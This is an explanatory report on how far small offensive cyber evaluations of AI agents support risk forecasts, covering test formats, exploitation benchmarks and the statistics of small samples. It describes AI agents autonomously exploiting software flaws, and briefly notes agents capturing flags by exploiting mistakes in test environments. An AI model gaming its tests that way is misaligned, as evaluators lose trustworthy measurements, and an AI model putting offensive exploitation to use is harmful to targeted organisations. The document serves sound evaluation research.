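# How far small offensive cyber evaluations of AI can be trusted for forecasting risk

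## What an offensive cyber evaluation is and what is inferred from it

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can break into computers. Evaluators set up their own software or network, give the system a goal such as reading a protected file, and record whether it succeeds. AI developers, government institutes, security firms and university groups run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to put on it and what to tell the organisations at risk. How far the results can be trusted became a pressing question on 1 December 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

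### Flaws, and who knows about them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its developers did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Identifying a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate achievements, and many tests measure only one of them.

Suppose a gym buys lockers whose keypads still accept a code that factory staff used for testing. The leftover code is the vulnerability, and a member who works out the digits and opens a door has an exploit. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, much as a consumer agency might list the locker defect in a numbered catalogue with a line or two of description. An advisory is like the manufacturer's notice to customers, which might say only that keypads made before March need replacing, or might print the code.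 Software advisories vary in the same way, and some include technical detail or a sample exploit.

As long as neither the gym nor the manufacturer knows about the code, it is a zero-day vulnerability. Once the notice is out, every gym that has not yet changed its keypads has a one-day vulnerability, meaning one that is public but not yet fixed on the target. A one-day vulnerability can be years old. An attacker can read about a one-day vulnerability before exploiting it, and how much of that material an agent had is central to the dispute over a 2024 study of such vulnerabilities. Some AI studies also use "zero-day" for a known flaw whose description they have hidden from the agent. That is a weaker condition, because the flaw may have been in the model's training data.

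### One run, from instruction to verdict

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and program that let it act. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command, without a human choosing the steps. The coding products Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are scaffolds of this kind. An evaluation score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

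*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of tests from Fudan University, describes how a single attempt, or run, proceeds. The software starts a copy of the target in an isolated environment and gives the agent one entry point, either a web address or a first machine on a network. The agent also receives written instructions at one of three levels of detail. At the lowest level, it learns only where the entry point is. At the middle level, it also learns which web pages contain flaws or, in the network tasks, how the network is laid out. The highest level adds the type of each web flaw or, in the network tasks, specific CVEs and hints. The agent then works until it stops or reaches its step limit. A separate program checks the agent's reported success against evidence from the target, and the software resets the target so that nothing left over from one run can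 help the next.

Scoring reduces hours of an agent's activity to a single result, often just solved or not solved. The same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so careful evaluators repeat each task.

### The main formats and their omissions

Some tests involve no hacking. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of exploitation tests, sorts earlier tests on a scale from security quiz questions and coding exercises to simulated multi-step intrusions. Only the practical formats produce runs of the kind just described.

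The oldest of these is the capture-the-flag task, a staged puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But the puzzle's designer has guaranteed that a solution exists, and usually that the route to it is short. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons AISI moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own networks. An agent can also get the flag without solving the puzzle as its designer intended. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points to research in which agents did this by exploiting mistakes in the test environment.

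In some evaluations, the agent has to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software by producing an input that triggers it. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, works this way. This format doesn't test whether the agent can find vulnerabilities itself, or whether it can take control of a program, which requires much more than making it misbehave.

Exploit development goes further by requiring the agent to turn a flaw into a working exploit with a concrete effect. The test still tends to begin at a service the evaluators know is vulnerable, so the agent does not have to find out where to look, and it ends before an attacker would use the access gained. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, describes single-task tests as very useful for isolating a skill but insufficient to capture real attacks, which often require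 several tasks in combination.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a sequence. The sequence begins once the attacker has access to the network, so the test leaves out whatever the attacker would have had to do to gain that access. AISI also noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Among newer ranges, some of those built by Liu and colleagues include decoy machines and host defences. Zero Energy, the AISI network of December 2026, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, but it is still a single network designed by one team and its partners.

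The last format is a search for unknown flaws, in which the agent examines real software where nobody has planted any. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses mobile devices, hosted services, databases and networks with their normal defences in place, and gives the models no hints about where to look or how to attack. This format comes closest to what a skilled attacker does, but nobody knows how many flaws there are to find, so there is no natural total against which to compute a success rate. If an agent finds nothing, it may have failed, or the target may have been sound. An expert must also confirm each reported flaw, and even a confirmed flaw does not amount to an intrusion.

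### From a score to a forecast

Imagine that an evaluator gives a new model twenty tasks and the agent solves twelve. At least six claims, each reaching further than the one before, can follow from that:

1. The agent solved twelve of these twenty tasks.
2. It would solve roughly 60% of similar tasks.
3. It is better at such tasks than the previous model, which solved eight.
4. Ability of this kind is doubling every few months.
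5. The model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer or a government has said extra safeguards are needed.
6. Real organisations will suffer more attacks, or worse ones.

Claim 1 is a record of events. It requires only that the environment worked and that the grader accepted real solutions and nothing else.

Inferring ability on similar tasks requires much more. The larger set of similar tasks must be defined, and the twenty tasks must be a fair sample of it. Evaluators rarely draw tasks at random; they pick ones they can rebuild and grade. There must also be enough tasks to keep luck from dominating the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes two further sources of error. Contamination, the presence of a task or its answer in the training data,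 inflates a score. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort put into getting the model to perform as well as it can, lowers it. The survey also cautions that results from tests in which a model reads a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code.

Comparing two models also assumes that they took the same test under the same conditions, which is why Liu and colleagues give models the same prompts and step limits. Otherwise, a gap between an old model and a new one may reflect a better scaffold, a longer time limit or a more helpful hint. Even under equal conditions, a gap of twelve against eight could be due to chance alone. Governments routinely make such comparisons. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ranked the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 against those of American models on several benchmarks.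 A ranking requires weaker assumptions than an estimate of ability, since a flaw in the tasks that affects both models equally may not change their order.

Measuring a trend requires keeping the measure fixed while the models change, which is difficult when models outgrow the tests. AISI writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it has tracked cyber ability since 2023 by building progressively harder evaluations. Irregular reports that models are saturating many established benchmarks, meaning that they solve nearly every task and their scores have little room to rise. Joining scores from different tests into one curve requires a common scale of difficulty. Extending the curve into next year also requires whatever drove past progress to continue at the same pace. When AISI's own measurements showed faster progress, it said it was unclear whether they marked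 a new trend.

Thresholds are also hard to apply because developers define them in words rather than scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm of this industry body has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, applies to a model that can either find and build working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. That wording doesn't set a passing score, such as twelve tasks out of twenty, so someone has to decide which results would satisfy it and whether a simulated network is an acceptable stand-in for "many" real ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the target changes over time, as new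 vulnerabilities appear and defenders repair old ones.

The final claim, about harm, depends on attackers and defenders as much as on models. For it to hold, attackers must be able to obtain the model, or one like it, without the safeguards that evaluators often switch off for a test. The model must give them something they lacked, such as skill, time or money. Their targets must be similar enough to the test environment, and defenders must not use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. AISI calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless states in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

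That may well be right. A national agency can also draw on incident reports and intelligence, so its forecast of harm can be sound even when the test behind it is weak. But the forecast then depends on the other evidence, and readers should be able to tell which evidence supports it.

### Why the samples are small

Every claim after the first would be easier to support with hundreds of varied tasks, but evaluators seldom have that many, mainly because tasks take so much time and expertise to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Tasks based on single vulnerabilities are quicker to make, but someone still has to find the right old version of the software, get it running, confirm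 that the flaw is present and reachable, and write a check that a false solution cannot pass. Few people can do this well, and the same people are best placed to read the logs afterwards for shortcuts.

The runs also take time and money. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy, and 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Totals rise quickly when a study tests several models and repeats each attempt. *AgentCyberRange* has fifteen web applications and eight networks, so testing six AI systems with three attempts at each target would take 414 runs, even without varying the hints.

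A dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median would cost about $2,000 in model usage, whereas a second network would take five months of specialist work. An evaluator with a limited budget will therefore find it much easier to add attempts than targets. More attempts on one network show how reliably an agent beats that network, but not how it would do on another.

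## The exploitation studies and how many tasks they used

Three early studies of whether AI agents can exploit software used 14 or 15 tasks each. All three came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and share several authors. They relied mainly on GPT-4, the most capable model of early 2024, ran it five times on each task, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Later benchmarks are larger. One has a hundred times as many tasks, but it tests something easier than exploitation.

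### Three studies from Illinois

The group began by building mock websites for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The sites had working databases and 15 flaws, which the researchers rated as four easy, six medium and five hard. The tasks ranged from simple database injection, in which a site runs a visitor's input as a command, to attacks that combined two flaws. GPT-4 had a web browser, a command line, a tool for running code and six public documents about web hacking. The researchers told it to hack the site without saying which flaw to look for, and they stopped each run after ten minutes.

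GPT-4 solved 11 of the 15 tasks (73%) at least once in five runs, but succeeded in only 32 of the 75 individual runs (43%) because it solved some tasks inconsistently. It solved two tasks in every run and three only once. If those three successful runs had failed, it would have solved 8 tasks instead of 11. GPT-3.5 solved one task, and eight open models solved none.

The researchers also sent the agent to about 50 live websites. They had favoured old sites, guessing that nobody maintained them, and left out ones that looked safe. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data and whose owner the researchers could not reach. This shows that the agent could find a flaw no researcher had planted, but a search for unknown flaws gives no usable success rate.

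Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) used 15 flaws in real software. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue, and one, a timing flaw in how shops handle database transactions, came from an academic paper. Two of the 14 share a CVE number, so they cover 13 catalogue entries. Most of the flaws were in web applications, with a few in Python packages and in software for running isolated programs. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

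Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities within five runs, which is the source of the study's much-quoted 87%. Its success rate in single runs was 40%. The researchers traced one of the two failures to a site whose menus the agent could not operate. They suspected a language mismatch in the other, since the detailed description was in Chinese and their instructions were in English. Neither explanation has much to do with how hard the flaw was to exploit, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in the set, the two failures lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points.

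Critics disputed the 2024 study's result because of what the agent could read beforehand. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws. It had correctly identified five, so finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty.

Nine other models, GPT-3.5 and eight open ones, exploited none of the flaws even when given the description. Two widely used scanning tools also scored zero, but that comparison is weak because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws and, as they note, the scanners do not exploit flaws on their own.

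The near-total failure without descriptions prompted the third study. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) replaced the single agent with a team. A planner explores the website, a manager assigns the work, and six specialists each try one kind of attack or tool. They tested the team on 14 web vulnerabilities, four rated critical, three high and seven medium. With GPT-4, it solved 42% of the tasks, or six of the 14, within five runs, and succeeded in 18% of single runs. Two open models in the same scaffold solved none.

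"Zero-day" in that title is used in a weaker sense, to mean known flaws that were hidden from the agents. The researchers withheld the CVE descriptions, chose flaws published after GPT-4's stated training cutoff, and checked that the agents did not look them up. Those precautions make the study a fair test of finding a flaw without being told about it. But human researchers had already found each flaw and judged it worth reporting, and the agents were given an application that was certain to contain one.

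The paper first circulated as a preprint in 2024, and some of its numbers changed before a conference published it in 2026. A later version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of attacks on Linux systems, describes success in the preprint as falling to roughly a quarter without the specialist agents. In the published version, removing them roughly halves it. Anyone quoting the study should therefore specify the version.

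The three studies are also not fully independent. Four CVEs appear in both the April 2024 set and the 14-flaw set, so the two studies of real software cover 25 different flaws, not 29. An agent that happened to be good at those four would score higher in both studies.

### Larger sets, and what they test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. The earlier benchmarks that included exploitation had between 40 and 200 tasks. Those with more than 200 tested other skills, such as reproducing a flaw or writing secure code.

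*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is one of the small evaluations and among the most cited. It uses 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks span six categories, including cryptography, forensics, web security and exploitation, so a Cybench score covers much more than breaking into software. The researchers wrote a solution for every task to confirm it was solvable. They also recorded how long the first human team to solve each task had taken, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times give the set an outside measure of difficulty, which the Illinois studies lack.

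In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with a single run at each. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, unless the researchers broke it into steps. AI World (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 40 on the first attempt, so the benchmark is now saturated.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) also has 40 tasks, but it uses real web applications. The researchers considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 rated critical. To solve a task, an agent must achieve one of eight outcomes, such as reading a protected file or logging in as the administrator. The researchers tested three agents, all using GPT-4o, and repeated the experiment five times. Within five attempts, the highest success rate was 13% without the CVE description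 and 25% with it. The abstract gives only the 13% figure, and the introduction attributes it to the setting with the description, so it is easy to misquote.

Open models scored zero in the Illinois studies, but more recent ones can solve some CVE-Bench tasks. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on version 2.1 of the benchmark. The best, Kimi-K2.5, solved 37.5% of tasks within 16 runs when it had the descriptions, and 45% with a scaffold that rewrites itself after each failure.

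*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) was much larger than the earlier studies, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. This was possible because Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds random inputs to open-source programs and keeps the input that triggers each flaw it finds. The researchers located each repair, had a language model turn the programmer's note on it into a short description, and filtered out unclear cases. Most of this was automatic, whereas each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 hours of a person's time.

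The automation also helps explain why the benchmark tests reproduction and not exploitation. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. A computer can check this for all 1,507 tasks without human help. The benchmark has four levels of information. At the lowest, the agent gets only the source code. The standard level adds a description of the flaw, the next adds a record of where the program crashed, and the highest adds the repair.

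In 2025 the best model on the full set of 1,507 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of them at the standard level. GPT-5 reached 22% on a random subset of 300 when allowed to reason at length. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Anthropic's own April 2026 report, lists Mythos Preview at 83.1% on the full set. By November 2026 scores above 80% were common on both Cybench and CyberGym, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

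Anthropic wrote that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough to measure the model. ExploitGym, which followed in May 2026, was one attempt to provide a harder benchmark. It contains 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use these to write an exploit that runs code the agent has no permission to run. In effect, the task begins where CyberGym's ends, and many of the flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection.

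Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13.4%. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model solved more than 15. When each model repeated the tasks it had solved with the defences switched back on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The two-hour limit also affected the results, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours in a longer experiment.

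The top ExploitGym score has since risen. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives the November score of a model that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. Comparing that score with the 17.5% to measure six months' progress is fair only if the time limit and the defences were the same. The highest possible score is also unknown, because the researchers have no working exploit for many of the tasks and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

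One model's measured lead over another in the same software can vary widely with the flaws tested, the defences and any human help. ExploitBench, a smaller benchmark from the same months, has 41 flaws, all in V8. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints from humans, reached the highest of five levels on 21 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. On ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 38 and GPT-5.5 solved 27. With defences on, those numbers fell to 17 and 3.

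### Eighteen Firefox patches

Some researchers still use small sets. In June 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 18 flaws. ("N-day" here means what this reference calls one-day.) The flaws were in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and its maker, Mozilla, had repaired them in two releases early that year. The researchers wanted to know how quickly a model could work backwards from a published repair to the flaw behind it. They gave each model the code change, the severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the repair. They withheld the advisory and cut off internet access.

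The test had two stages. A model first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the repaired one. With three runs per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 did this for two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. For the flaws with a successful crash, the models then had three more runs to build a working exploit. Opus 4.5 built none, Opus 4.8 built two and Mythos Preview built eight. Opus 4.8 was therefore much further behind Mythos Preview on exploits than on crashes.

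The researchers then repeated the crash stage 50 times per flaw with three of the models, for 2,700 runs in total. Mythos Preview solved seven of the flaws in all 50 runs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Fifty runs per flaw give much better evidence of consistency than three or five, but they still cover only 18 flaws in one component of one browser, tested outside the browser.

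A companion test on Windows partly addresses that limit. It used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and gave the models only the compiled program, without source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and built full exploits for eight. No other model built a full exploit, although Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws. In both tests, older models were fairly good at reaching a flaw but poor at exploiting it. Similar results on two quite different programs are more persuasive than results from either set of about 20 flaws alone.

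### The studies side by side

| Study | Date | Tasks | Runs per task | Information given | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, mock websites | Feb 2024 | 15 | 5 | Web address, general hacking documents | GPT-4: 11 of 15 |
| Fang and colleagues, one-day flaws | Apr 2024 | 15 | 5 | CVE description | GPT-4: 13 of 15 (1 of 15 without the description) |
| Zhu and colleagues, agent teams | 2026 (preprint 2024) | 14 | 5 | No description of the flaw | GPT-4: 42% |
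| Zhang and colleagues, Cybench | 2024 | 40 | 1 | Task text and starting files | 17.5% in 2024; 100% reported in 2026 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench | 2025 | 40 | 5 | With and without CVE description | GPT-4o: 25% with, 13% without |
| Wang and colleagues, CyberGym | 2025 | 1,507 | 1 | Source code and description | 17.9% in 2025; 83.1% in 2026 (crashes only) |
| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | May 2026 | 898 | 1 | Source code, description, triggering input | 17.5% in May 2026; 48.5% in November |
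| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | June 2026 | 18 | 3 per stage | The repair and both versions of the program | Mythos Preview: 14 crashes, 8 exploits |

### How a flaw becomes a task

None of these sets is a random sample of the flaws that attackers could use. Nearly all the software is open-source, with the Windows test as the main exception, because researchers need old versions that still have the flaw. By the time a CVE appears, the maker has usually fixed the product. Researchers can download old versions of open-source software, but they can rarely get old versions of commercial programs.

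The researchers must also be able to reproduce the flaw themselves. For their April 2024 study, Fang and colleagues discarded CVEs with missing components, broken installations or vague descriptions. They name the 14 they kept but don't say how many they started with, so readers can't tell what share they kept. ExploitGym reports keeping 185 of 403 candidates for its browser tasks. Discarding flaws that are hard to set up probably makes a test easier than real-world exploitation, since the remaining flaws have clear descriptions and behave predictably, but none of these studies measured how much easier.

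A task also needs a clear pass or fail, which is largely why the early sets consist of web flaws. Zhu and colleagues say they chose their 14 web flaws because many flaws outside the web need a complicated environment or have no definite point at which an attack has succeeded. CyberGym's tasks all involve memory-handling errors in C or C++ programs, because existing tools detect those errors automatically. Anthropic chose Windows flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine, since a program can check for that control with one command. As a result, high scores on CVE-Bench and CyberGym concern almost entirely different weaknesses, and neither set covers phones.

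Selecting flaws by severity rating adds another bias. CVE-Bench includes only flaws rated critical, and these may well be easy to exploit, because the rating combines ease of exploitation with potential damage. The source of the flaws also affects scores. In ExploitGym, agents did better on browser flaws reported by people than on those found by an automated search, probably because people tend to report flaws with an obvious use. The same models would have scored higher on a benchmark with more human-reported flaws.

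The last common filter is to choose flaws published after a model's training data ends, which guards against contamination for that model but not for later ones. All 14 flaws in the agent-team study were new to GPT-4, but models trained since could have seen them in training. Because CyberGym includes flaws from as far back as 2017, it compared four 2025 models on flaws from before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. The later groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws, of which the models reproduced between 4 and 11. Numbers that small could hide a sizeable effect, and the comparison predates the models that now score above 80%.

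## What a success rate on few tasks can and cannot show

In an April 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 13 out of 15 when given CVE descriptions. That score is only a loose estimate of how it would have done on other flaws of the same kind, because another 15 flaws would probably have produced a different count. A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Few evaluations report one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

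### Intervals for 13, 1 and 0 out of 15

The calculation starts from a simple model of how the count arises. Suppose there is a large stock of similar flaws and the agent would succeed on a share p of them. Researchers draw n flaws at random. Each draw then works like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k successes:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

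The flaws can vary in difficulty as long as the researchers draw them at random, because a mixture of easy and hard ones only changes p. "Success" has to mean what the study counted, which here is at least one working exploit in five runs.

An exact interval excludes every value of p that would make the observed count too surprising. If p were 60%, the agent would solve 13 or more of 15 flaws about 2.7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 2.5%, so the interval includes 60%. At 59% the chance falls to 2.3%, which is below the cut-off. The same check on the chance of solving 13 or fewer excludes values above about 98%. GPT-4's interval therefore runs from 60% to 98%.

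GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws without the descriptions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for its success rate. For the nine models that exploited none of the flaws, the upper limit is the success rate p at which 15 straight failures would happen 2.5% of the time, so (1 − p)^15 = 0.025 and p is about 22%. A model that fails on all 15 might still be able to exploit about one in five similar flaws.

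| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 15 | 60% to 98% | 62% to 96% | 69% to 104% |
| 1 of 15 | 0.2% to 32% | 1% to 30% | −6% to 19% |
| 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 0% |

### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

The last column of the table comes from the formula that most evaluators use when they give error bars at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula, which extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate r, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve.

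The bell-curve formula for a margin of error works poorly with only 15 results. A bell curve is symmetrical and has no end, but the distribution of a count near 0 or 15 is lopsided and stops at that limit. The formula can therefore give ranges that include impossible success rates, such as 104% or −6%. It also calculates the spread from the observed rate, so if the agent fails every task, the spread is zero and the formula implies complete certainty that the agent can never succeed.

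In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from success rates they had chosen, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the standard "95%" interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. If all 15 results are failures, for example, every resample is also 15 failures, so the interval contains only 0%. Arawjo, using separate simulations, also warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items.

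Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but recalculates its width for each candidate value of p, so the interval never shrinks to zero width. A Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For 13 successes in 15 tasks, both intervals run from 62% to 96%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval needlessly wide. In this case it extends about two points further at either end, but the exact method never contains the true rate less often than its stated confidence level.

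The disagreement with Miller is narrower than it appears from the title. Miller was writing about question-and-answer benchmarks, with examples that have from 164 to 9,622 questions, and the formula works well on thousands. It is unreliable when evaluators apply it to a set of 15 exploits. Arawjo has written software that prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude the agent-team study with its 14 flaws. That minimum is a choice, though, because the exact interval for six of 14 is still valid, although it is wide, running from 18% to 71%.

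### Two results on the same tasks

A small sample can still be enough to detect a large difference. GPT-4's intervals with and without the descriptions do not overlap. Because both conditions used the same 15 flaws, comparing the results flaw by flaw would be more precise. Miller advises comparing models question by question in this way, since a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty.

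McNemar's exact test is the standard way to compare two conditions on the same tasks when each result is either solved or not solved. It ignores every task on which the conditions agree. If neither condition were better, each remaining task would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

Luck in the runs is a poor explanation for GPT-4's 13 successes with the description against one without it. If GPT-4 also solved that one flaw with the description, the results differ on 12 flaws, all in favour of the description, and the p-value is 0.0005. If that flaw was instead one of the two it failed with the description, the split is 13 to 1 and the p-value is 0.002.

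The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 crashed the program through two of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 through 11. Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's flaws in that model's own order of difficulty, so readers cannot tell which flaws both models solved. If they solved none in common, the split is 11 to 2 and the p-value is just under 0.023. If Opus 4.8 also solved both of the older model's flaws, the split is 9 to 0 and the p-value is 0.004.

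Opus 4.8's 11 crashes and Mythos Preview's 14 are too close to establish that Mythos Preview is better. At best for Mythos Preview, it solved every task Opus 4.8 did and three more. If the two models were equally capable, all three of those disagreements would favour the same model a quarter of the time, so the p-value cannot be below 0.25. Getting below the conventional 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same model. The working exploits are better evidence of Mythos Preview's lead. On Firefox it built eight and Opus 4.8 built two, which gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many flaws both models exploited. On the 21 Windows flaws it built eight and no other model built any, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

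A reader who searches a results table for striking pairs needs a stricter significance threshold. Xiao and colleagues tested six models on Firefox, which makes 15 pairs. The simplest correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 15, giving 0.003. Even in the best case, the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 narrowly misses that threshold. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when the comparisons share tasks, and someone who had planned in advance to compare an old model with its successor would not need it.

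Comparisons within a small set are even weaker evidence. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, which means it exploited all four of the older ones. This difference is not evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the older flaws, because if its two failures had fallen at random among the 15 flaws, both would have been among the 11 newer ones 52% of the time. The sample is also far too small to rule memorisation out.

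### How many tasks are enough

Turning Miller's standard error around gives the number of independent tasks needed for a chosen margin E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The margin of error is widest when the success rate is near 50%. At that rate, 15 tasks give a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 25 percentage points, and 40 tasks give about 15. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 tasks, and narrowing it to 5 takes about 385, because halving the margin always takes four times as many tasks.

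Cybench and ExploitGym each began with a top score of 17.5%, but Cybench's score is less certain because it has fewer tasks. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 33% for Cybench, with seven of 40 tasks solved, and about 15% to 20% for ExploitGym, with 157 of 898 solved.

Detecting a small difference between two models takes even more tasks. Miller calculates that it takes about 969 questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This figure is a mistake, because the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the two models' scores gives about 727, but the order of magnitude is right.

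Repeating the same tasks removes only the luck within each task. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance in a model's score. With 18 tasks and the same correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a reliably detectable gap of about 43 points for one run per task and about 20 points for fifty, the number in Anthropic's longest Firefox experiment. Further runs would barely help. These figures are rough because the formula relies on the bell curve, but they show why 900 runs on 18 flaws give less information than 900 separate tasks would. Miller warns against pooling all the runs as if they were separate questions.

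### Tasks that resemble each other

Every figure so far assumes that the tasks are independent, but a model that knows Firefox's JavaScript component well may do well on many of the 18 flaws at once. The Illinois set is more varied, but three of its 15 flaws are in add-ons for the publishing system WordPress, and five are cross-site scripting flaws. In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's code on to other visitors.

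Related tasks carry less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a formula from survey research for how much less. If m tasks come from each source and ρ measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n tasks are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Qiu drew 100 school mathematics problems either from 100 different templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points to 9.2, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the right answer only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming jobs, the effect was milder. Forty tasks from two software projects were worth about 26 drawn at random.

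Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.04 for the software projects. If the Firefox flaws were as loosely related as tasks from one software project, 18 of them would count as about 11 independent flaws for measuring how a model does on software in general. If they were as alike as variants of one mathematics problem, they would count as little more than one. That second figure is surely too low, because Mythos Preview solved some of these flaws every time and others never or rarely. But ρ cannot be estimated from 18 flaws in a single program, because the estimate requires flaws from at least one other program for comparison. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one project and computed the interval by resampling whole projects, the interval never contained the right answer.

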